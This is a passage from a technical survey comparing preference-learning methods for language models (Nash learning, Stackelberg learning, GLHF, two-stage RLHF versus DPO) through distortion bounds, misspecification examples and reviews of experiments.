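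Adding a KL penalty makes the target depend on the anchor, though still not on the sampling policy. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD to find the Nash policy in this case. In Nash-MD, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the latest policy converges when the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. Self-play as used in online IPO may be less stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to stabilise it with a proximal-point method, which uses self-play updates to solve a sequence of games, each with a penalty on large moves from the previous solution.

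### How much average utility each method can lose

A policy can win comparisons without being useful on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this gap by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. Their bounds assume unlimited comparisons, an unrestricted policy and a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person, in which b is how sharply choices respond to utility.

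Everything is relative to the quantity

$$D(b)=\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which approaches 1 when b is small and b/2 when it is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(b) | D(b) |
| Two-stage RLHF and DPO | above D(b), at least about b for large b, at most D(b)² | can grow exponentially in b |
| Any method with one comparison per person | at least D(b) | at least D(b) |

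Without a KL limit, IPO has the same distortion as two-stage RLHF and DPO, because all three choose the response with the highest win rate. If a person would choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and D(b) is about 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. For RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, the upper bound on distortion is about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

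The proof for Nash learning is short. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(b(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;b\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(b)-\frac12}{b}.$$

The fraction ¼ is the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and b. Because the right-hand side is linear, averaging over people replaces u and v with average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The right-hand side must be too, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(b) times the Nash policy's. With a KL limit, the argument holds only if both policies satisfy the limit, and it works for any sampling policy that gives every response some probability.

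No method can do better with only one comparison per person. Suppose b is 4.6 and 2.3% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the others. People then split evenly between any two responses, so a method can't tell from the data which response is special, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other. If there are many responses, the method would almost never guess the right one.

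The exponential loss for RLHF and DPO arises when the sampling policy differs greatly from the anchor. A numerical version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues uses three new responses, D, E and F, with b = 10. Their utilities are 0.1, 0 and 1 for nearly everyone, but 0, 1 and 0 for one person in a thousand. F makes up 99.9% of the sampled responses, and D and E make up 0.05% each.

Almost every comparison involving D or E is therefore against F. E beats F about 0.10% of the time, because of the small minority, and D beats F about 0.06% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit so gives E a higher reward than D, although 73% of people prefer D to E. If the anchor gives F almost no probability, the policy has to choose between D and E, and both RLHF and DPO choose E, whose average utility is about a hundredth of D's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between D and E, and chooses D.

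If the responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's loss can be unlimited at any value of b, but the Nash bound still holds. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the sampling policy and the anchor are the same, so the exponential bound doesn't apply to every dataset. These results describe worst cases, so they rank the methods by what each can guarantee. A typical population may lose much less under any of these methods.

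### Mixed answers

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so the Nash policy mixes several. For example, suppose 40% of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% ranks them B, C, A, and 25% ranks them C, A, B. The Nash policy then gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Pásztor and colleagues object that this randomness is undesirable where users need consistent answers.

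Munos and colleagues see an advantage in the Nash policy. In their cyclic example, a tiny change in the sizes of the groups switches the RLHF solution completely from one response to another but changes the Nash policy's probabilities only slightly.

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower sees the response before moving. Without KL penalties, the game therefore has a solution in which neither player randomises.

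With the three groups above, the Leader answers A because at most 60% of people prefer another response to it, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C. The Follower then offers C, the response those 60% prefer. If it keeps improving on its own answers, it offers B and then A, so a user can see every response in the cycle. Because the Leader always answers A, it loses to C 60% of the time, whereas the Nash policy never loses more than half the time.

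In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Leader performed about as well as an approximate Nash policy, and the Follower outperformed both RLHF and Nash learning. The Follower's success is partly due to extra computation, since it starts from an answer that another policy has written.

### Minorities

In the A, B, C example, the Nash policy always answers A, even though 40% of people rank A last, because its objective depends only on whether a policy wins. Kim and colleagues give the example of two responses that divide the population almost evenly. Without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning give everyone the response with slightly more support. A KL penalty makes this less extreme. With an even anchor and τ = 0.1, a 60% majority gets its preferred response 73% of the time. That figure depends on τ and the anchor as well as on the size of the majority.

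Mixing doesn't guarantee fair representation either. In the cyclic example, the group that makes up 35% of the population gets its favourite 20% of the time, while the group that makes up 25% gets its favourite 30% of the time.

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise data can't determine those shares exactly. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but the first choices are then split between B and C instead of A and C.

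The comparisons do limit the share of people who can rank each option first, and Kim and colleagues' method uses these limits to construct a roughly proportional policy. In the main A, B, C example, at most 60% of people can rank A first, since only 60% prefer it to B. Similarly, at most 40% can rank B first and at most 10% can rank C first. Because the three shares sum to 100%, at least 50% must rank A first and at least 30% must rank B first. The true shares are 60%, 40% and 0%.

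A proportional policy would therefore give response B much of the time, although a majority prefers A. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards the response that beats all others. Their measure of proportionality counts only first choices, so it ignores whether people would be content with their second choice. It also measures only how often each response appears, so a policy can be proportional without giving each response to the people who want it.

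Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the distortion bound for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Suppose 60% of users have utility 1 for one response and 0 for another, and the other 40% have the opposite utilities. Always giving the first response achieves the highest average utility of any single policy, but the minority's average utility is 0.

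GLHF trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, its distortion is at most D(b) within every group. Because the groups may overlap, one cannot simply train a policy for each. Ten groups could produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, most with little data. GLHF avoids splitting the data by combination, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups still require more data.

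In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the utility of its best single policy with GLHF, compared with 78% with Nash learning. GLHF requires the developer to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, so it can't protect a minority that nobody has identified.

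### The learned judge

As in online IPO, a fitted preference model replaces human judgements during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes the preference model is known. In practice, they suggest starting with a language model prompted to compare responses, then training it further on human choices. The resulting policy is a Nash policy for the fitted preference model. If that model favours long answers more than people do, the policy will learn to write long answers, and the distortion bound for human preferences no longer applies.

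Stackelberg learning doesn't remove this dependence, because its Leader and Follower compete under the same kind of judge. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to make training less dependent on a single opponent and, in one version, on a single source of preferences. Each policy competes against several others, which in practice include earlier versions of itself. The researchers report better results than two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

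Their convergence guarantee, however, requires all players to share one judge. If all opponents are copies of the current policy, the update is the same as in ordinary two-player self-play, and so is the effect of an error in the judge. The version with several judges could in principle reduce the influence of any one judge's errors, but it has no formal guarantee.

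## Errors in the reward model: two-stage training against DPO

DPO can have a wrong reward model even though it doesn't train a separate one. Every policy has an implicit reward, so choosing a class of policies also chooses a class of rewards, and DPO's reward model is wrong if the true reward lies outside that class. This qualifies the claim by Xu and colleagues that DPO tolerates a wrong reward model because it has no separate one. Whether DPO or two-stage training loses more performance depends on whether the policy or the reward model is more restricted, and on the number of comparisons.

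### The rewards that a policy class can express

Shi and colleagues write F for the reward functions that the reward model can represent and Π for the policies that the language model can represent. The implicit reward class is then

$$\mathcal F_\Pi=\Big\{\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;:\;\pi\in\Pi\Big\}.$$

Freezing some of a model's layers during training shrinks Π, and F_Π shrinks with it.

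Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO does when the true reward r\* is outside F_Π. With unlimited labels, it picks the member r of F_Π that minimises

$$\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

where n(y, y′) is how often the pair occurs and the divergence compares two yes-or-no probabilities. An error on a rare pair costs almost nothing, even if the pair contains the best response.

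Their three-response example, introduced earlier, has rewards 2, 3 and 1 and a policy with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the third response's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two, even though its true reward is the lowest. The table gives the outcome at β = 1 with a uniform anchor.

| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
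|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs are 1 against 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

Two-stage RLHF uses the same inflexible policy class, so it can't reach the ideal policy either. But in RLHF, θ is evaluated by the rewards of the responses the policy would produce, whereas in DPO it is evaluated by how well the implicit rewards match the recorded choices. The best-fitting and best-performing policies are the same only if the class contains a perfect fit.

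Both methods produce a policy that maximises the second-stage objective for some reward. The two-stage policy is the best available one for the fitted reward model. DPO's policy π_θ is optimal for its own implicit reward, because with that reward the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π_θ), which is largest when π = π_θ. Comparing the methods therefore means comparing the policies that the two rewards lead to.

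### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

Shi and colleagues answer this question for unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the anchor also generated the compared responses. They measure the KL-regularised value. The reward class is adequate if it contains r\*, and the policy class if it contains the ideal policy π\*.

Their examples again use three responses. The small policy class is the one above, with θ between −2 and 2. The small reward class requires the third response's reward to be the average of the other two. The table gives the values these examples imply at β = 1 with a uniform anchor. The true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, except in the last row, where they are 24, 12 and 0.

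| Policy class | Reward class | Best value in the policy class | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Too small | Adequate | 9.93 | 9.93 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Adequate | Too small | 11.59 | 8.00 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Too small | Too small, same rewards as the policy class | 20.34 | 15.60 | 15.60 | 20.34 |

When both classes are adequate, two-stage RLHF recovers r\* and then π\*, while DPO recovers π\* directly.

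When only the policy class is too small, two-stage RLHF can't do worse than DPO, because it still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. In the example, responses 1 and 2 are equally good and response 3 is bad. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ up, comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of 1 with 2 hold it at zero. DPO therefore leaves all three responses equally likely, regardless of β and of how bad response 3 is. Two-stage RLHF gives one of the good responses a probability of 0.87 and response 3 a probability of 0.12.

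When only the reward class is too small, DPO has the advantage instead. The best reward model in the class gives all three responses the same score, so the second stage has nothing to optimise and the policy stays at the anchor. DPO's policy class is unrestricted, so it recovers π\*.

A developer can often avoid that situation by using a copy of the policy as the reward model, because any language model that can represent π\* can also represent r\* through its implicit reward. The problem arises when the developer chooses a weaker reward model, for example because it takes less compute to run. Reward models are seldom larger than the policies they train, and InstructGPT's was much smaller than its largest policy.

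When both classes are too small but F and F_Π contain the same rewards, two-stage RLHF and DPO give the same policy. Both minimise the same loss over the same rewards, so they find the same reward, and Π contains the policy with that implicit reward.

If one class contains the other and both are too small, either method can do better. A richer reward class usually helps two-stage RLHF, but the proofs show only that exceptions exist, and the exceptions can be contrived or tiny. In one exception, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks response 2 below response 3. Two-stage RLHF still scores 0.729 against DPO's 0.667, because this wrong reward happens to move the policy away from response 3. In another, a richer reward class makes two-stage RLHF do worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005 on a value of 0.89.

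### When new comparisons help

Online DPO keeps collecting comparisons of responses sampled from the current policy or from distributions based on it. In the last row of the table, this raises the value from 15.60 to 20.34. Under the original sampling policy, comparisons of response 2 with response 3 are as common as comparisons of 1 with 3, and the two move θ in opposite directions. As the policy shifts towards response 1, it rarely generates 2 or 3, so the share of draws that pair 2 with 3 falls from 22% to 0.4%. These pairs then have little effect on θ, which rises to its limit.

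New comparisons don't help in the row where only the policy class is too small. Responses 1 and 2 are equally good there, and whenever θ moves away from zero, the new comparisons push it back. Shi and colleagues prove this for the PILAF sampling scheme, and a direct calculation gives the same result when both responses come from the current policy. Sampling can change which errors DPO makes, but not which rewards the policy class can express.

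The DPO loss responds to an error in a reward gap roughly in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid at that gap. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero but 0.018 at a gap of 4, so DPO does little to correct errors on pairs with large gaps. PILAF compensates by sampling these pairs more often, in inverse proportion to the slope. Each step of online DPO then approximates a step that directly increases the KL-regularised value.

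The approximation gets worse as rewards become more extreme. If the true rewards range from 0 to R and every implicit reward gap is within δ of the true gap, the relative error in each pair's contribution is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R+\delta)},$$

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. For δ = 0.1, this bound is 5% at R = 1 and 60% at R = 4.

Online DPO also gets labels for new pairs, while the two-stage method in these comparisons trains its reward model once, on the original data. A developer could instead use the new labels to refit the reward model, so the gain in the last row is evidence for collecting new labels rather than for DPO itself.

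### Repairing the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that doesn't require new comparisons. It adds auxiliary variables to the implicit rewards in the DPO loss, so the policy's parameters alone no longer have to fit every preference.

The variables can't be completely free, or they would explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. The restriction comes from how two-stage RLHF responds to a reward. If β is large, the policy stays near the anchor, and its parameters move by approximately

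$$\theta-\theta_0\approx\frac1\beta\,I^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)\,r(y)\big],$$

where θ₀ is the anchor's parameter setting, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the response probabilities. Some changes to r leave the average on the right unchanged, so they don't affect the two-stage policy to this order. The auxiliary variables may make only changes of this kind.

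In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, changing the reward of response 3 alone has no first-order effect on θ. An auxiliary variable can therefore account for response 3's low reward, so θ only has to fit the gap between responses 1 and 2. The solution is θ = −0.5/β regardless of how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears sometimes. The policy now moves towards the best response instead of away from it.

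The correction is approximate. At β = 10, it gives θ = −0.050, close to two-stage RLHF's −0.053. At β = 1, it moves θ only half as far as two-stage RLHF does, to −0.5, and the average reward is 2.20 instead of 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO outperformed DPO in small decision problems and in language-model alignment.

### Why the policy is a harder target than the reward

A policy class is more likely to be too small than a reward class of the same size. The reward model only scores complete responses, whereas the policy must assign a probability to each token before the rest of the response is generated, and the right probability depends on what will probably follow.

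Shi and colleagues express this through a function q\*. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the ideal probability of the next token is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big).$$

For the last token, q\* is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token, it looks one step ahead and averages over the anchor's next token s:

$$q^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s|x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

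Suppose a response consists of an opening and an ending, and the reward is 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one, whatever the opening. The anchor produces a good ending 90% of the time after the first of two openings and 10% of the time after the second. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the anchor's odds of choosing the first opening by 4.1. If the anchor were equally good at finishing both, the ideal policy would leave those odds unchanged. The reward model only has to distinguish good endings from bad ones, but DPO has to learn a preference between openings that depends on how often the anchor ends each one well.

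Two-stage RLHF must eventually produce the same policy, but it learns the token probabilities in the second stage, from responses that it generates and scores. This requires computation rather than human judgements, whereas DPO has to learn the probabilities from the comparisons. Shi and colleagues think this is why a small reward model can be good enough when a small policy isn't.

### Needing more comparisons

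The harder target can make DPO need more data, even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where each token is described by d features. Only k of the first token's d features affect the reward, so the reward model's target for that token is a list of d numbers, most of them zero. DPO's target for that token also includes the average effect of the second token under the anchor. In this task that effect can involve all d features, so all d numbers can be nonzero.

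They measure error as the average squared difference between the fitted and true reward gaps on the n pairs in the dataset.

| Method of fitting | Error, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k non-zero parameters | k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its parameters | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | d / n |

They also prove that no way of fitting the DPO model can improve on d/n in the worst case, once n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors.

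With realistic sparsity, the reward model's advantage over DPO is smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, that puts k log d at about 1,400 to 2,600. If the hidden constants are equal, the reward model's error is then roughly one third to two thirds of DPO's.

The reward model that achieves this rate has to search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. The penalised reward model is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies. With 4,096 features, that range starts at around 17 million comparisons, where the error bound for the penalised model is about 40 times the bound for DPO. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the penalised model has an advantage over DPO.

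The lower bound also treats DPO's target as an arbitrary list of d numbers. In the construction, the target's dense part comes from the anchor, which the developer has, so a modified DPO might be able to calculate that part and estimate only the sparse remainder. Ordinary reward-model training imposes no sparsity. The mathematical result covers only two-token responses, although the general argument about q\* applies to longer ones.

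### What the linear bounds add

Shi and colleagues build on an earlier comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). That paper models the reward as a weighted sum of d_R features and the logarithm of the policy, up to normalisation, as a weighted sum of d_P features. It measures how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting a KL penalty.

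When the reward and policy classes are both adequate, the shortfall contains a penalty term proportional to β and an estimation term. The estimation term is about √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. DPO therefore needs an intermediate β, because lowering β shrinks the penalty term but raises the estimation term. If β is √(d_P/n), DPO's estimation term becomes √(d_P/n), so the method with fewer parameters to learn has the better rate. With n = 10,000 comparisons, d_R = 100 reward features and d_P = 1,000 policy features, the estimation term before constants is 0.10 for two-stage RLHF and 0.32 for DPO.

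When the reward isn't linear in the features, the bound for two-stage RLHF gains a constant equal to the error of the best linear fit. The bound for DPO gains β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal one. Nika and colleagues conclude that lowering β can make the extra term for DPO vanish, while the constant for two-stage RLHF remains.

That conclusion doesn't hold in general, because the ideal policy also changes with β. One example is the case where DPO leaves three responses equally likely, now with rewards 1, 1 and 0. As β falls, the ideal policy gives response 3 less and less probability, so the divergence of DPO's policy from the ideal grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. The product of β and this divergence is 0.29 at β = 0.1 and 0.33 at β = 0.01. DPO's expected reward is 2/3 for every β, a third below the best possible. A two-stage method whose reward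 model uses the same features has the same shortfall, as the equal-class result requires.

### Is DPO's bias of a lower order?

Guo claims that a departure of size γ from the Bradley–Terry model worsens DPO's performance in proportion to γ, but that of two-stage RLHF only in proportion to γ², even though both methods fit the same choices. Suppose the true reward implies an 80% preference and a tenth of the answers are random (γ = 0.1), so that people choose the better response 77% of the time. Both DPO and the reward model fit the 77% figure. A more flexible reward model would fit that figure more closely but would not recover the 80%.

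Shi and colleagues show that when F and F_Π contain the same rewards, two-stage training and DPO fit the same reward and therefore give the same policy, so the claimed difference can't arise. Their proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so the result holds even when that model is false. Any difference must come from unequal classes, different regularisation, or imperfect training.

The loss is proportional to γ when measured in expected reward, and to γ² when measured in KL-regularised value. With two responses, a uniform anchor and β = 1, either method gives the better response 77% of the time instead of 80%. The expected reward falls by 0.042, and halving γ to 0.05 halves this loss. The KL-regularised value falls by only 0.0027, and halving γ cuts this loss to a quarter, because small deviations from the maximum of an objective reduce its value only to second order.

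Guo also reports a simulation with 500 items. The following expected rewards are for the widest network tested.

| γ | DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| 0.10 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| 0.20 | 0.734 | 0.841 |

In the simulation, two-stage RLHF loses less than DPO. When γ doubles, its loss rises from 0.056 to 0.101, a factor of 1.8, and DPO's loss rises by almost the same factor. A loss proportional to γ² would have quadrupled. The simulation thus suggests that both methods have a first-order loss in γ, and that it is smaller for two-stage RLHF.

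### Tests on GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data. For the true reward, they used an existing model that scores harmlessness.

The weak policy was trained with the first half of the model's transformer blocks frozen, while the strong policy was trained in full. The strong reward model was the harmlessness scorer itself. The weak reward model was the fine-tuned model with an added output layer that produces a single score, and only that layer and the last block were trained on the dataset's safety preferences.

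The main comparison was between two-stage RLHF and online DPO, not ordinary DPO.

| Policy | Reward model | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Two-stage RLHF, clearly so when rewards are large |
| Weak | Strong | Two-stage RLHF |
| Strong | Weak | Online DPO |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO |

In the first row, the rewards were multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4. The gap was clearest with a multiplier of 4, where, according to the theory, online DPO's objective is furthest from the true value.

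The results match the predictions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class size. The strong reward model involved no learning, so two-stage RLHF optimised the same score that the researchers used to evaluate it. The weak reward model learned from the dataset's labels, which may disagree with the harmlessness scorer, so part of its weakness may come from the labels rather than the frozen layers. Freezing half of a policy also doesn't prove that the ideal policy is unattainable. Three seeds of one small model can show that the ranking reverses when the weaknesses are swapped, but not where the reversal would happen in a larger system.

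A separate experiment tested data efficiency by fitting a reward model and a DPO policy to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once using judgements of which response was better overall and once using judgements of which was safer. Both models started from the same fine-tuned network and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model recovered preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This is consistent with the sparse-reward argument, but also with any other explanation of why implicit rewards might generalise poorly.

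### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines one such reason. Its main finding is that implicit reward models depend more than explicit ones on the particular words in a response, so they are less accurate when new responses express similar content in other words.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the model's final layer. The score that determines the probability of token v is w_v · h(x), where h(x) is the network's internal summary of the prompt and w_v is a list of weights specific to that token. DPO uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, which is

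$$\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)=(w_{y_w}-w_{y_l})\cdot h(x).$$

A training step therefore changes only the weights of those two tokens. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" leaves the implicit rewards of "correct" and "wrong" unchanged. An explicit reward model takes the prompt and response together as input and computes u · h(x, y), with the same weights u for every response. Training it to prefer "yes" changes u, which also raises the score of "correct" if the network represents the two responses similarly.

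In practice, DPO also changes the network's internal representations, so some of what it learns carries over to other words. The paper also analyses a reward model that scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when prompted for a verdict. This model uses the language model's ordinary output layer, but the verdict tokens are the same for every response, so the obstacle in the example does not arise.

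Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which first proved that equal reward and policy classes lead to equal performance. They suggest that judging a response is often simpler than generating one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from few comparisons and narrow the search to policies that score well under that rule, while DPO has to search the larger policy space directly.

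*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges part of this account, because an implicit reward can rank good responses correctly even when the model can't produce them. If training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves a wrong proof at one in a billion, the implicit reward ranks the two correctly, but the model will still almost never write the correct one. Difficulty in generating good responses therefore doesn't by itself explain why an implicit reward ranks them wrongly, though it may still explain why a policy needs more capacity or data to use what it has learned.

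### Larger comparisons

Shi and colleagues cite several larger studies in support of their theory. They note that Razin and co-workers, using Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, found DPO's implicit rewards worse than explicit reward models on general preferences and mathematics. That study most closely matches the claim about data efficiency because it compares the rewards themselves, whereas studies that compare finished policies change more things at once.

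The best-known of these studies, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% on mathematics and 1.2% in general domains when used to train Tulu 2 models. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Scaling up the reward model improved mathematics by up to 5% but had little effect elsewhere. These results support the view that two-stage RLHF benefits from a good reward model, but PPO also trains on responses it generates itself, so its lead over DPO can't all be attributed to the reward model. The small gains outside mathematics suggest that a better reward model doesn't reliably produce a better policy.

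*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared the two methods using a perfect reward signal, on a safety task and on the APPS programming problems. Two-stage RLHF was stronger with Llama models, as the theory predicts for an adequate reward and an inadequate policy. But a perfect signal scores every new response correctly, which gives PPO far more information than DPO gets from a fixed set of comparisons, so the result doesn't show which method makes better use of the same human judgements.

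For the opposite case, Shi and colleagues cite the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO beat PPO on film reviews. They attribute the result to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. However, DPO also beat PPO with the true reward. A weak reward model can't explain that result, so the PPO runs were probably poorly optimised as well.

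*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* varies the size of the models. Shi and colleagues read its results as evidence that a policy needs to be larger than a reward model to avoid misspecification, and that online DPO adds little when the policy is too small. The online DPO experiments used Pythia-1.4B. The results fit the theory, but a small policy may also be harder to train, and comparing final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

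In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to use the reward model more directly. They score a set of candidate responses with it, calculate the best probabilities for that set under a KL penalty, and train the policy to match them. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this picked the preferred response in 56.0% of test pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO, averaged over three seeds. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers call the results preliminary and say PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison, because DPO had no access to the reward model's scores.

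## A wrong reference policy in the KL penalty

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both penalise distance from a reference policy, and a developer can supply the wrong one, such as a model fine-tuned on poor answers. In their table, Xu and colleagues classify PPO-type methods as robust to a wrong reference policy and DPO-type methods as not robust. If the reference policy is used only in this penalty and the rewards are right, most of this difference disappears. Both methods then arrive at the same policy when given the same wrong reference policy, and a small β removes nearly all the damage. If the rewards are wrong, a good reference policy may be the only thing that prevents a bad final policy, and PPO-type methods lose their robustness too.

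### The two bounds

Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Let n be the number of records, v the complexity of the policy class, and e_r the root-mean-square error of the reward model. Let e_ref be the root-mean-square distance from 1 of the ratio between the supplied reference policy and the correct one. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are

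$$\text{PPO-type:}\quad \beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+e_r,\qquad\qquad \text{DPO-type:}\quad e^{-c/\beta}+\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The constant c is a reward gap by which the best response beats the second best for every prompt.

The policy trained by PPO maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty, so it does at least as well on that objective as the best policy. Its true reward can be lower than the best policy's only because of the reward model's errors on the two policies' responses, the KL penalty, or the finite sample of prompts. The coverage assumption limits how much the reward model's errors grow when the policy changes. It also limits the KL divergence, so the penalty adds at most a constant times β to the shortfall.

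This proof uses the correct reference policy in the penalty, so it does not cover PPO with a wrong one. The argument still works with a wrong reference policy, but the constant in the bound changes. If the best policy always gives the best response, the penalty can be as large as β log(1/p), where p is the probability that the supplied reference policy gives that response. A reference policy that makes the best response a thousand times less likely than the correct one does adds 6.9β to the bound. The published bound includes this dependence in its constant and does not show it separately.

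In DPO, a wrong reference policy shifts the implicit reward of each response by β times the logarithm of the ratio between the correct and supplied probabilities. If the policy class can't compensate for this shift, the implicit rewards have an error of order √(v/n) + β e_ref. A policy's log-probabilities depend on reward divided by β, so the proof divides this error by β. This cancels the β in front of e_ref and leaves a term of order e_ref that doesn't shrink as β decreases.

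DPO's bound also needs stronger assumptions. The policy class must be able to express the true reward, and both the correct and supplied reference policies must give every response a probability of at least some ε. If ε = 0.001, a prompt can have at most 1,000 possible responses, far fewer than a language model can produce.

Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds are tight. The terms in √(v/n) match known lower bounds. For PPO, they describe a case with linear rewards and normally distributed prompts in which the gap grows in proportion to the reward error. For DPO, they state that a constant error in the reference policy causes a constant gap. This is true at a fixed β, but the gap need not persist as β falls.

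The paper's recommended β for DPO also appears to be the reciprocal of the correct value. The paper sets β to C log n/c so that the first term, e^(−c/β), becomes n^(−C), but this requires β = c/(C log n). With c = C = 1 and n = 10,000, the printed formula gives β = 9.2 and a first term of 0.90, whereas its reciprocal gives β = 0.11 and a first term of 0.0001. The rest of the paper's calculation is consistent with the reciprocal.

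### Three responses and a wrong anchor

Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0 and −1. The developer intends to use a reference policy that makes them equally likely, but supplies one that gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the worst response is the most likely.

With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, two-stage RLHF and DPO both produce the supplied reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. At β = 1, the three probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with the intended reference policy, and 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28 with the wrong one.

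The table gives the expected reward for several penalty weights. For the IPO results, the three responses are sampled equally often and only the reference policy changes.

| β or τ | Two-stage RLHF and DPO, intended anchor | Two-stage RLHF and DPO, wrong anchor | IPO, intended anchor | IPO, wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.064 | 0.135 | −0.402 |
| 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.587 | 0.265 | −0.293 |
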